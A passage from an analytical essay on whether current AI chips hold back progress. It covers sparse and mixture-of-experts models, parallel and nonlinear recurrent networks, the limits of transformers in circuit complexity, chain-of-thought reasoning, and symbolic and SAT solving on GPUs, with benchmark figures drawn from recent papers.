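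With 2 billion parameters, the sparse model processed text 20.5% faster than its dense counterpart and trained 21.9% faster, in part because the memory it saved allowed larger batches. A model with half a billion parameters trained 1.5% slower. The dimensions of the 2-billion-parameter model show why skipping over 99% of the neurons gained so little:

| Part of the model | Multiplications per word (millions) | Skips inactive neurons? |
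|---|---|---|
| Attention: weight tables | 638 | No |
| Attention: comparing words | 159 | No |
| Feedforward: gate table | 438 | No |
| Feedforward: up and down tables | 877 | Yes |
| Output layer | 101 | No |

The figure for comparing words assumes that each word is compared with about 1,000 earlier ones, the average for the text length in the experiment. The up and down tables account for only 40% of the arithmetic, so removing them completely would make the model at most 66% faster.

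If the dense model takes 100 units of time, the sparse one takes 83. About 60 of those 83 units, or nearly three quarters, come from the parts left dense, assuming that time is proportional to arithmetic. In another experiment, Cetin and colleagues raised the penalty until less than one neuron per layer was active on average, at which point the up and down tables took almost no time. The model still took about 77 units, a speedup of only about 30%. So of the other 23 units in the sparse model's time, roughly 17 come from packing and from operations that take more time than their arithmetic suggests, and the remaining 6 or so come from work on the active neurons.

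The same training kernels gave considerably larger speedups on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, where dense multiplications took about twice as long as on the H100. Sparsity seems to offer little benefit on the best AI chips partly because they run dense multiplications so fast.

### Fast feedforward networks

TwELL computes the whole gate table to identify which neurons it can skip. *Fast Feedforward Networks* (Peter Belcak and Roger Wattenhofer, 2023) had already proposed a way to avoid this by arranging the neurons in a binary tree. The program computes the neuron at the top, goes left or right depending on whether the result is positive, and repeats this at each neuron it reaches until the bottom.

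*Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) applied this to BERT, an early transformer. Each feedforward layer had 4,095 neurons but used only 12 of them for each word, so in theory it could run 341 times faster. On a CPU it ran 78 times faster than the best dense routine, but on a GPU it ran only 3.15 times faster, about 1% of the theoretical gain. Each step down the tree depends on the one before, and words that take different paths need different weights, so the GPU can't easily combine the work into one matrix multiplication.

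They argued that a routine in the chip maker's own library might deliver the full 341-fold gain. This seems optimistic for GPUs, because different words would still need different weights. The network also nearly matched a dense model on most of a set of language tests, but on one of them, CoLA, it scored 35.1 against 45.0 even after twice as much training, a weakness no chip could fix.

The design has not spread to leading models. One follow-up, *Enhancing Fast Feed Forward Networks with Load Balancing* (2024), was a student term project. Poor hardware support probably contributed, but a layer that ran three times faster on a GPU should still have attracted interest if its quality had held up at larger scale. Developers could also already get much of the same saving from a design that suited their chips.

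### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large feedforward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each word and runs only the best few. The layer's output is

y = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x represents the word, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Each expert is an ordinary dense network. The chip gathers all the words that go to the same expert and processes them as one matrix multiplication, so the model skips most of its weights without the chip handling any scattered zeros.

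*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the mixture-of-experts design to 1991. That version ran every expert on every input, so it saved no computation. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and others introduced a large-scale version that ran only a few experts on each input. In 2020, Google's GShard used the design in a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 TPUs. Mixtral, a widely used open model, adopted it in 2023. According to NVIDIA, nearly all leading frontier models have used it since early 2025.

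So the sparse version took three years to reach very large scale at Google and about eight to become standard, even though it suited accelerators. Li describes two obstacles. An expert learns only from the words the router sends it, so some experts may hardly train while popular ones receive more words than they can handle. The experts are also spread over many chips, which have to exchange words at every layer that uses experts. Adoption was slower than Alexander's account would suggest. But ordinary dense models kept improving throughout those years, so laboratories could wait, and they might move faster on something they needed.

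The hardware also influenced the design. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters, uses 8 of its 384 experts for each word, so an average expert receives one word in 48. Rubin needs about 208 inputs per weight table to keep its matrix units busy, so a model like this must process about 10,000 words at a time. To limit communication between chips, DeepSeek-V2 restricts each word to experts on a few chips, even if better experts are on others.

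### A saving or an ability

Poor support for sparsity makes a sparse network slower to run but doesn't change what it can compute. A program can always fill in the zeros, multiply as usual and get the same answer. Belcak and Wattenhofer suggest checking their work this way, by computing all 4,095 neurons and masking out all but the chosen 12. Researchers can therefore test on ordinary chips whether a sparse network is more capable, as long as the advantage shows at a size they can run densely. The slowdown is also limited, because a network with a fraction d of its values non-zero needs at most 1/d times as much arithmetic when run densely. That is twice as much at 50% sparsity and 20 times at 95%.

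In direct comparisons, sparse models have mostly reduced computation. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) introduced a Google family with both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* compares a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each word with a dense model of 31 billion. The sparse model scored 82.6 to the dense model's 85.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 77.1 to 80.0 on a programming test. It came close with about an eighth of the active parameters, but it showed no ability that the dense model lacked.

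Besides lowering cost, sparse weights have the benefit of making a network easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that the parts of a network responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones with similar prediction error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such models take substantially more computing to train than usual and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Better hardware might help with the first problem, but that would make AI easier to inspect rather than supply an ability that AGI needs.

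A large enough saving in arithmetic can determine what a laboratory is able to build, because no laboratory has an unlimited budget. Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion parameters per word, and using all 1.04 trillion would take about 32 times as much arithmetic. Selecting among smaller components may be better still. Cetin and colleagues cite UltraMem, a design with up to 20 million small memory slots that can outperform mixture-of-experts models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computing. They also cite PEER, which chooses among more than a million single-neuron experts and leaves 99.99% of them inactive. Running all of PEER's experts would take 10,000 times as much arithmetic as running only the chosen ones, which would be impractical. Chips built for matrix multiplication could therefore cause a long delay if AGI needed selection this fine at very large scale and coarser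 experts couldn't substitute for it. Results so far show that finer selection can be more efficient, but not that any ability requires it.

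## Recurrent computation

Filling in the zeros lets an accelerator run any sparse network at a limited extra cost. Recurrent networks have no such fallback, because their steps have to wait for one another. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. In the simplest version, the state after item t is

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

where xₜ represents the item, W is a table of weights, and tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The best-known recurrent networks, the LSTM (1997) and the GRU (2014), add gates that control how much of the old state survives each step.

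The waiting is mainly a problem in training. A transformer processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document at once, whereas a recurrent network needs 4,096 steps in a row to read 4,096 tokens, and another 4,096 in reverse to work out how to change its weights. A recurrent network is at no disadvantage when generating text, because LLMs already do that one token at a time.

Each step also uses the GPU inefficiently. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan et al., 2026) explains that a GPU splits the multiplication by W among its multiprocessors, so each one computes only a piece of the new state. The next step needs the whole state, so the multiprocessors must exchange pieces through main memory thousands of times per document. FlashRNN, a set of kernels from 2025, avoids this by dividing the state into blocks that a single multiprocessor can handle. But to use the tensor cores, it has to process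 sequences in groups of 16, and large models often leave too little memory for that many. With four sequences, 75% of the recurrent arithmetic is wasted on padding.

### How a linear recurrence runs in parallel

Removing the tanh changes the problem completely. Take a state that is a single number, with the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ depend only on item t. Two steps in a row give

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

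which has the same form as one step. A GPU can therefore merge steps before it knows the state they will start from. The procedure is called a parallel scan. Here it is for four steps, each written as a pair (a, b):

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) |
| After round 1 | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | (3, 5) | (2, 13) |
| After round 2 | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | (6, 8) | (12, 21) |

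In round 1, every position merges with the one before it, all at the same time. Position 4, for example, becomes (2 × 1, 2 × 4 + 5) = (2, 13), which covers steps 3 and 4. In round 2, every position merges with the one two places back, so position 4 now covers all four steps. If the state starts at zero, the second number in each pair is the state after that step, giving 1, 4, 8 and 21. Running the rule one step at a time gives the same numbers.

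Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so 4,096 tokens need only 12 rounds. The GPU does more arithmetic in total than it would step by step, but it has plenty of spare arithmetic units.

With the tanh left in, two steps give tanh(a₂ tanh(a₁h + b₁) + b₂), which no single pair of numbers can describe. The expression gets longer with every merge, so evaluating it after a thousand merges takes as long as running the thousand steps.

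The same problem arises when the state is a list of d numbers and aₜ is a d by d matrix. Steps can still be merged, but each merge requires multiplying two matrices, which takes about d³ multiplications. Most linear designs therefore use diagonal matrices, in which each number in the state affects only itself and a merge takes d multiplications.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Computer scientists study the limits of parallel computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in its longest chain, where each gate needs the output of the one before it. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. In the class NC1, the gates are simpler, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so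 doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe that NC1 contains more, though this is unproven.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They speculated that every design as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. If so, the parallelism that lets laboratories train such models at scale also restricts what the models can compute. The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a real transformer may still easily solve problems outside TC0 at ordinary lengths.

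The usual example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is tracking a shuffle. If five cups start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CABDE. Because the order of the swaps matters, counting the swaps of each kind is not enough, as counting flips would be for a light switch. Tracking five objects through a long list of arbitrary rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can do it for lists of every length. Mishra and colleagues write that following a chess game or a running program is at least as hard. Linear recurrent networks with diagonal transition matrices have the same limit as transformers.

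This example is weaker evidence for the hardware objection than it seems, because the task doesn't need a serial machine. Any two consecutive rearrangements can be combined into one, so a parallel scan can track a million of them in 20 rounds. The task does need more depth than a fixed stack of layers provides. Linear recurrent networks with more expressive transition matrices can in principle do it in parallel, though they are harder to train stably.

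A network doesn't always learn what it can represent. Mishra and colleagues trained several networks to track three objects, a problem within TC0, over 128 steps and then tested them on up to 512. One linear design with richer tables was nearly perfect up to 256 steps and then got worse, while a GRU and their own nonlinear network stayed at 99.5% or better throughout.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested whether networks could predict which of two ways a small program full of forward jumps ends. On programs with up to eight jump targets, a one-layer LSTM was right on 97% of new examples and the best transformer on 68%. The transformer had scored 99% on its training examples, so its errors on new ones came at least partly from memorising the training examples instead of learning the rule. With up to 16 targets, the LSTM scored 95% and a 16-layer version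 of Mamba, a linear recurrent design, scored 88%.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, proposing that for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and modelling changing systems, more parallel computing is not enough and progress requires longer chains of dependent steps. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth, or number of parallel rounds, that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. The cup problem is parallel by this definition.

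Part of their case is a theorem about diffusion models, which produce images or text by removing noise over many steps. If the network that removes the noise is limited to TC0, the whole model is too, however many steps it takes. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

Other parts depend on the unproven assumption that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. Under that assumption, predicting some very simple systems is inherently serial. One is Rule 110, a row of on-off cells in which each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems in which even an approximately optimal policy has to be serial.

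The claim that real tasks such as answering mathematical questions are inherently serial is a conjecture. Liu and colleagues point out that school mathematics problems can be written as networks of arithmetic operations, and that evaluating such networks is inherently serial in general. But the theory describes what happens as the number of steps grows, and a school problem has only a few. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method might solve most cases that arise in practice, or come close enough to the right answer.

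They cite suggestive experimental evidence. In one comparison, a model did better on mathematics tests by writing one long chain of reasoning than by writing many short ones and taking a vote, with the same total number of tokens. In another, a network that learned to control a simulated humanoid improved more from doubling its depth than from becoming 16 times wider. Both gains came from more serial computation on ordinary accelerators.

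### Writing out the steps

The main reply to these limits is that a transformer can do serial work by writing out intermediate steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes these steps before its answer and reads each one back as input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof explicitly excludes models that read their own output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains intuitively that a transformer's depth limits how many serial computations it can do without written steps, but writing T steps lets it do T.

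For the cup problem, a model can write down the new order after each move. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for this task and every other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do. A number that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds little. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows the same way, a class called P (*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises this result). *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that, for any reasonable allowance of steps at least as large as the input, raising the allowance to a power even slightly above 1 lets transformers solve problems they couldn't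 solve before.

These theorems concern what some set of weights could compute, and training might not find those weights. But chain-of-thought reasoning already works well in commercial models, so today's AI can do long serial computations.

To generate each new token, a transformer runs a pass through the whole model, and attention compares the token with all the earlier ones. Writing 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons in each attention calculation, and writing 100,000 takes about 5 billion. A recurrent network does the same amount of work at every step, and GPUs can run nonlinear recurrence efficiently once training is over. In one test by Mishra and colleagues, their recurrent model generated text 2.67 times as fast as a transformer when serving 32 sequences at once.

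Keiblinger accepts that chain-of-thought works when the information to be tracked is easy to write down, but argues that it leaves a weakness in perception. At each token, a transformer still has to interpret its whole context with a fixed number of layers. An agent that works for weeks also has to discard or summarise old text eventually, and then, like a recurrent network, it has to choose what to forget. This worry is reasonable for very long tasks, but the summaries are themselves a kind of recurrent state, and models can write them on existing chips.

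### ParaRNN: guessing every state at once

Two recent projects try to make nonlinear recurrence practical to train, in nearly opposite ways. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, a project at Apple, run the steps in parallel by means of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated correction. For a sequence of L tokens, they treat the L hidden states as unknowns in L equations, each of which requires a state to equal what the network would compute from the one before. The procedure is:

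1. Guess all the states at once, by computing each as if the state before it were zero.
2. For each position, measure how far the guess is from what the previous guess implies. Call this error rₜ.
3. Approximate the network near each guess by a straight line with slope Jₜ. The corrections δₜ then follow the linear rule δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ.
4. Solve for all the corrections with a parallel scan, add them to the guesses, and repeat from step 2.

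Three repetitions were enough for both networks tested. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore takes about 33 rounds of merging instead of 2,048 steps in a row. Working backwards to find the weight changes is already a linear problem, so it needs only one scan.

The speed-up reached 665 times, but this was over a naive step-by-step program, and a careful one such as FlashRNN would have narrowed the gap. The training times are more informative. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 520 milliseconds for a transformer, 613 (18% longer) for the modified GRU and 715 (38% longer) for the modified LSTM, both of which are nonlinear.

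The LSTM and GRU also predicted text well. At that size, the LSTM had a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, better than the transformer's 9.55 but worse than the 8.62 of Mamba-2, a linear recurrent network. With 400 million parameters, the transformer had done better than both the LSTM and the GRU. On a test of whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, single layers of the two nonlinear networks scored 100%, while a transformer layer and a Mamba-2 layer did little better than chance.

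To get this speed, Danieli and colleagues had to make the networks' recurrent weights diagonal. For a state of d numbers, Jₜ is a d by d table. In the 7-billion-parameter models d was 1,024, so full tables for one sequence would have taken more than 4 gigabytes for each of the four parts of each layer. Diagonal weights cut this to about 4 megabytes for the GRU. But they also stop the numbers in the state from influencing one another from step to step, except within the pairs that make up the LSTM's state. Later layers mix the numbers, but that mixing doesn't feed back into the recurrence.

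Mishra and colleagues object that the diagonal form substantially reduces what the network can express. They also say that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need, so running the steps in order might be faster. The first objection is more serious. The second hardly applies to the two networks Apple tested, but Danieli and colleagues themselves warn that each new design needs checking, and in the worst case the method needs as many repetitions as there are tokens. Mishra and colleagues do, however, suggest that such methods could speed up their own network.

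### M²RNN: making each step suit the tensor cores

M²RNN keeps the steps in order and makes each one suit the GPU. Its hidden state is a table H instead of a list:

Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The lists kₜ and vₜ come from the current token. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other produces a table of new information to write into the state. The forget gate fₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep. It depends only on the token, so the GPU can compute the gates for a whole document in advance.

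Each layer has many such tables, each 64 by 16 with its own 16 by 16 matrix W. Multiplying a table by its W is a small matrix multiplication that fits the tensor cores even with a single sequence, so it doesn't need FlashRNN's padding. One multiprocessor can also keep a table in its fast memory from step to step.

The larger benefit is that the network itself has more memory. In a model with 410 million parameters, the state of each layer grew from 1,360 numbers to 86,016. An ordinary recurrent network that stored a state of that size as a single list would need a W with 7.4 billion weights in every layer, while M²RNN needs about 21,500. Perplexity fell from 33.45 for a plain recurrent network to 26.41 with the larger state, and to 22.97 when the forget gate was also added. Mishra and colleagues conclude that earlier nonlinear networks did badly at language mainly because their states were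 too small, not because they were nonlinear.

They then trained hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Each model has 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.1 billion are active for each token. The table gives perplexity on a Wikipedia-based test.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 |
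| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 13.10 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and one M²RNN layer | 13.07 |
| Hybrid with M²RNN | 13.00 |

The paper's headline gain of 0.4 to 0.5 points was measured at two model sizes against hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design. The gain over the Mamba-2 hybrid was only 0.10 points. On long documents, one M²RNN layer raised the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's average score from 23.1 to 30.4 but lowered the Mamba-2 hybrid's from 18.8 to 13.1.

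M²RNN still has to process tokens one by one. Judging from separate tests of all-M²RNN models and transformers, M²RNN seems to train about 2.7 times more slowly than a transformer on texts of 4,096 tokens and 4.5 times more slowly on texts of 16,384. With only one M²RNN layer out of 40, the slowdown was much smaller, as Amdahl's law would predict, at less than 6% for both lengths. When texts of 128,000 tokens were split over eight GPUs that had to wait for one another, a hybrid with one M²RNN layer trained 26% more slowly than a hybrid without one, but still 2.6 times as fast as a transformer.

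These penalties are modest given how poorly this kind of computation is supposed to suit GPUs, and Mishra and colleagues describe their kernels as relatively unoptimised. Each of their larger experiments took 64 H100s for 14 to 20 hours, which costs less than $4,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A company, or even many university groups, could afford to test such an idea at this size.

### Much longer sequences

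The drawbacks look worse for someone who wants to train a recurrent network on very long experience. Keiblinger built a model that predicts the next keystroke in a text editor from what is on screen. A transformer processes each screen of 7,680 characters, and LSTM layers connect one screen to the next. After 4,000 training steps, prediction error was 4.69 with sequences of two screens and 0.61 with sequences of 1,024.

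Keiblinger calls this work a "near worst case" for current hardware because it is serial, limited by memory, made up of small kernels, and often dependent on the CPU. A training step on a sequence of 1,024 screens took 20 minutes. Keiblinger expects that any ability to plan far ahead would require sequences of at least 100,000 screens. If the time per step grew in proportion to sequence length, 4,000 steps at that length would take about 15 years.

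But much of that time has little to do with recurrence. Each step covered 512 recordings, or about 4 billion characters, and the part of the model that connects the screens did only about 6% of the arithmetic in the forward pass. The rest went into reading individual screens, which more GPUs could do in parallel. Keiblinger also processed the screens one at a time in the backward pass to save memory. So far the model's output isn't clearly different from that of an ordinary language model, so the benefit of such long training is still speculative.

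It is also unclear how much better another chip could do. Liu and colleagues ask hardware designers for processors with higher clock rates and less data movement, and give Cerebras's wafer-sized chip as an example. Higher clock rates alone would help little, since the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz and a B200 runs at nearly 2. Most of the possible gain would have to come from shortening the pauses between steps, when a GPU moves data or launches a kernel. M²RNN already avoids many of those pauses in software when the state fits on one multiprocessor.

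### Which recurrent layers laboratories adopted

Linear recurrence has spread fairly quickly. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in December 2023, with a parallel scan designed for GPUs. Mamba-2, released in May 2024, restricted the recurrence further so that the GPU could process chunks of text by matrix multiplication on its tensor cores. Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model without attention, and AI21 Labs' Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, came out the same year. Mishra and colleagues list hybrids from Nvidia and IBM among the production models of 2025, and describe one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones as common practice. Olmo Hybrid, which also combines linear recurrence with attention, followed in 2026.

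The first commercial hybrid appeared after a few months, and large companies adopted the design after about two years, whereas mixture-of-experts models took about eight years to become standard. This supports Alexander's view that laboratories now move faster. It also shows that they will replace most of a transformer's attention layers when they see an advantage.

But laboratories adopted the version that suits the chips. Mamba and Mamba-2 save memory and time on long texts, and they got their speed by dropping the nonlinear step that makes older recurrent networks good at tracking changes. The adoption of linear layers is therefore weak evidence of how quickly laboratories would adopt a method that had to stay nonlinear to be useful.

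Nonlinear recurrence may be a case of recognition delay. Linear networks had table-shaped states by 2020, and M²RNN put one into a simple nonlinear network in 2026. Between those dates, nonlinear networks had a reputation for modelling language poorly, partly because their states were small. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, even a GRU, a design from 2014, had slightly lower (better) perplexity than a transformer at 7 billion parameters (14.80 against 14.94). However, the GRU was far worse at finding facts in a document, averaging 25.2 against the transformer's 45.5.

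The loss from that delay looks small so far. Adding a nonlinear layer now increases training time by only a few per cent, and the measured gain over the best linear hybrid is about 0.1 points of perplexity. Chain-of-thought reasoning already supplies much of the serial computation that such layers would provide. A lack of recurrence would therefore delay AGI only if the advantage of recurrence is limited to networks that are nonlinear throughout and trained on far longer sequences than anyone has yet tried.

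## Symbolic reasoning and search

A recurrent network has to take its steps in order, but at least it does the same arithmetic at every step. A symbolic program often lacks even that regularity, because the result of one step determines what the program does next and which part of memory it reads. Symbolic computation works on explicit facts, rules and formulas, and has several main branches:

- Logical inference derives new facts from known ones. If A connects to B and B connects to C, a program can derive that A connects to C.
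- Constraint solving looks for values that meet a set of conditions. The standard case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which every variable is either true or false.
- Program search generates candidate programs and runs them to find one that does a given task.
- Probabilistic circuits are networks of sums and products that compute exact probabilities. A product combines independent parts, and a sum takes a weighted average of alternatives.

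Researchers use the term "neuro-symbolic" for systems that combine such methods with a neural network.

### A small search, step by step

Dai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboSAT*, a paper from Nvidia, use a SAT problem with four variables as their example. Each line is a clause, and at least one part of every clause has to be true:

```
(1)  x₁ or x₂
(2)  x₃ or x₄
(3)  not x₁ or not x₃
(4)  not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄
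(5)  x₁ or x₄
```

A modern solver alternates between guessing a value and working out what the guess forces. One possible run is:

1. Guess that x₂ is true. This satisfies clause 1 and forces nothing else.
2. Guess that x₁ is true. Clause 3 now forces x₃ to be false, and clause 4 forces x₄ to be false.
3. Clause 2 has no true part left, so the guesses conflict. The solver adds a new clause, "not x₁ or not x₂", and withdraws its guess about x₁.
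4. Since x₂ is still true, the new clause forces x₁ to be false, and clause 5 then forces x₄ to be true. Every clause now holds, and x₃ can take either value.

Today's solvers handle industrial formulas with millions of clauses and spend most of their time working out forced values, according to *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026). The clauses that contain a given variable may be anywhere in memory, and the solver doesn't know which clauses it will need next until it has dealt with the current ones. A GPU running one such search would fetch scattered data, send its threads down different branches and leave most of its arithmetic units idle.

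The best algorithm for CPUs makes the mismatch worse. It watches only two parts of each clause and skips the clause until one of them becomes false. This avoids much work, but when a watched part becomes false, the solver has to search the clause for another part to watch and update its lists. Nadel and colleagues say that CPUs, unlike GPUs, handle this kind of update well.

### How much time the symbolic part takes

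*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six neuro-symbolic systems on a machine with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia A6000 GPU. The symbolic share in the table includes probabilistic circuits and similar models.

| System | Task | Symbolic share of runtime | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Proving geometry theorems | 63.8% | 82% |
| R²-Guard | Detecting unsafe text | 62.7% | 87% |
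| GeLaTo | Writing text that meets set conditions | 36.6% | 75% |
| Ctrl-G | Filling gaps in text | 63.9% | 83% |
| NeuroPC | Classification | 50.5% | 89% |
| LINC | Logical deduction | 34.8% | 83% |

AlphaGeometry's symbolic part did only 19.3% of the arithmetic, and its average operation took about seven times as long as a neural one. *NSFlow* (2025) reports a larger gap in a system called NVSA, whose symbolic part did 19% of the arithmetic but took 87% of the runtime. Its average symbolic operation therefore took almost 30 times as long as a neural one.

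In the roofline analysis, memory limits the speed of the symbolic parts. One logic kernel kept the GPU's arithmetic units 29% busy, compared with 98% for matrix multiplication, and used 70% of the memory bandwidth, compared with 40%.

These systems are not a random sample, because Wan and colleagues were designing a chip for symbolic work and chose systems that do a lot of it. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021), Susskind, Arden and colleagues studied three earlier systems and found that the neural part took more time than the symbolic part wherever they could clearly separate the two. Faster GPUs have probably increased the symbolic share of running time since then, as Amdahl's law predicts.

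The proposed chip, also called REASON, would sit beside a GPU. It arranges simple units in trees, and each unit can add, multiply or compare, so the same circuits can evaluate a probabilistic circuit or check clauses. Wan and colleagues report these gains:

| Compared with | Speed | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Orin NX (a small GPU for robots) | 51 times | 310 times |
| A6000 | 12 times | 681 times |
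| V100 | 4.9 times | 802 times |
| A100 | 1.6 times | 268 times |

The GPU results are measurements on real hardware. The REASON results come from a simulator and from power estimates based on a circuit layout.

Wan and colleagues describe the gains over the Orin NX and A6000 as end-to-end, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. AlphaGeometry's neural part took 36% of the runtime. If that part stayed on the same GPU, even an infinitely fast symbolic chip could make the whole system only 2.8 times faster, so the larger gains seem to apply mainly to the symbolic work.

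A speed-up of 1.6 times over the A100, a GPU from 2020, would not justify waiting years for a new chip, but the savings in energy and silicon are much larger. REASON would use 2.12 watts and cover 6 square millimetres, about a hundredth of the A6000's area, even with an older manufacturing process. Chips like this could make symbolic work much cheaper for a laboratory with many independent problems to solve, even if they didn't make any single search much faster.

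### Rewriting symbolic work for GPUs

Programmers have already closed part of the gap in software. Probabilistic circuits are the easiest case because they consist of ordinary arithmetic, although their connections are irregular. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) turned logical formulas into circuits of sums and products and rearranged them into layers that a GPU can evaluate in parallel, which was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, a system that groups the connections into blocks that suit tensor cores. It trained large circuits 10 to 100 times faster than earlier systems. New kernels in *Speeding up Log-Sum-Exp* (2026) ran such circuits about 1.7 times as fast as PyJuice. A researcher who tested probabilistic circuits on a GPU before 2024 would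 therefore have badly underestimated how fast the same chip could run them.

SAT is harder to rewrite, but Dai and colleagues found a way to express part of it as matrix multiplication. One table has a row for each clause and a column for each variable and its negation, with a 1 wherever that item appears in the clause. Each column of a second table holds one complete guess. Multiplying the tables counts how many parts of each clause a guess makes true. For the problem above, two guesses give:

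| Clause | All four variables true | Only x₂ and x₄ true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

A zero marks a clause that fails, so the guess on the right solves the problem. The GPU tests many guesses at once and improves them by gradient descent until they satisfy more than 99% of the clauses. It then passes the values with the highest confidence to 100 CPU threads, which finish the job with a conventional search. On public test problems, the combination was up to 200 times faster than a leading CPU solver.

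This method can find a solution but can't show that none exists without trying every possible guess. This seriously limits its use for reasoning, because a common way to prove a statement is to show that its opposite has no solution. *GaloisSAT* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and reports speed-ups of up to 8.41 times on problems that have solutions, but only 1.29 times on problems that don't.

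Nadel and colleagues instead kept the usual search and ran thousands of copies at once. Their program looks for many different solutions to the same formula, which engineers use to test chip designs. It abandons any copy that reaches a conflict, without analysing the conflict. On a single GPU, it was 83 to 1,571 times faster than a leading program on one CPU core, depending on the set of problems. If a 60-core CPU ran 60 copies of the rival program with no loss of efficiency, the GPU program would be 1.4 to 26 times faster. The CPU program did better on five problems where solutions were so rare that learning from conflicts helped.

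Nadel and colleagues also reviewed earlier attempts to speed up SAT solving with GPUs and found none in which a GPU worked out forced values faster than the standard CPU method. GPUs can therefore help a lot with running many searches, but a single hard search is still better run on a CPU.

### Computers built for symbolic AI

Symbolic AI once had its own hardware. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built computers for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold such computers in the 1980s. Lisp programs follow links between items in memory and check the type of each item as they run, and these machines did the checks in hardware. The market collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money.

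Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent more than ¥50 billion over about a decade on parallel computers for logic programming. Its engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but few people outside the project wanted them. The first Connection Machine, from the American company Thinking Machines, had 65,536 very simple processors. Danny Hillis designed it to search networks of linked facts. Most customers wanted to do scientific calculation, so the company added circuits for that to the next model. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994.

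In all three cases symbolic AI had suitable machines and still didn't produce general intelligence. A better chip could hardly fix two of its main problems. People had to write the facts and rules by hand, and the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer 100 times faster can handle only six or seven more variables in the same time.

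This history is evidence against the idea that symbolic methods failed because they lost a hardware lottery. It is weaker evidence about the future, because those machines were far less powerful than current ones and had no capable neural network to supply the facts or guide the search.

### Leaving the symbolic part on CPUs

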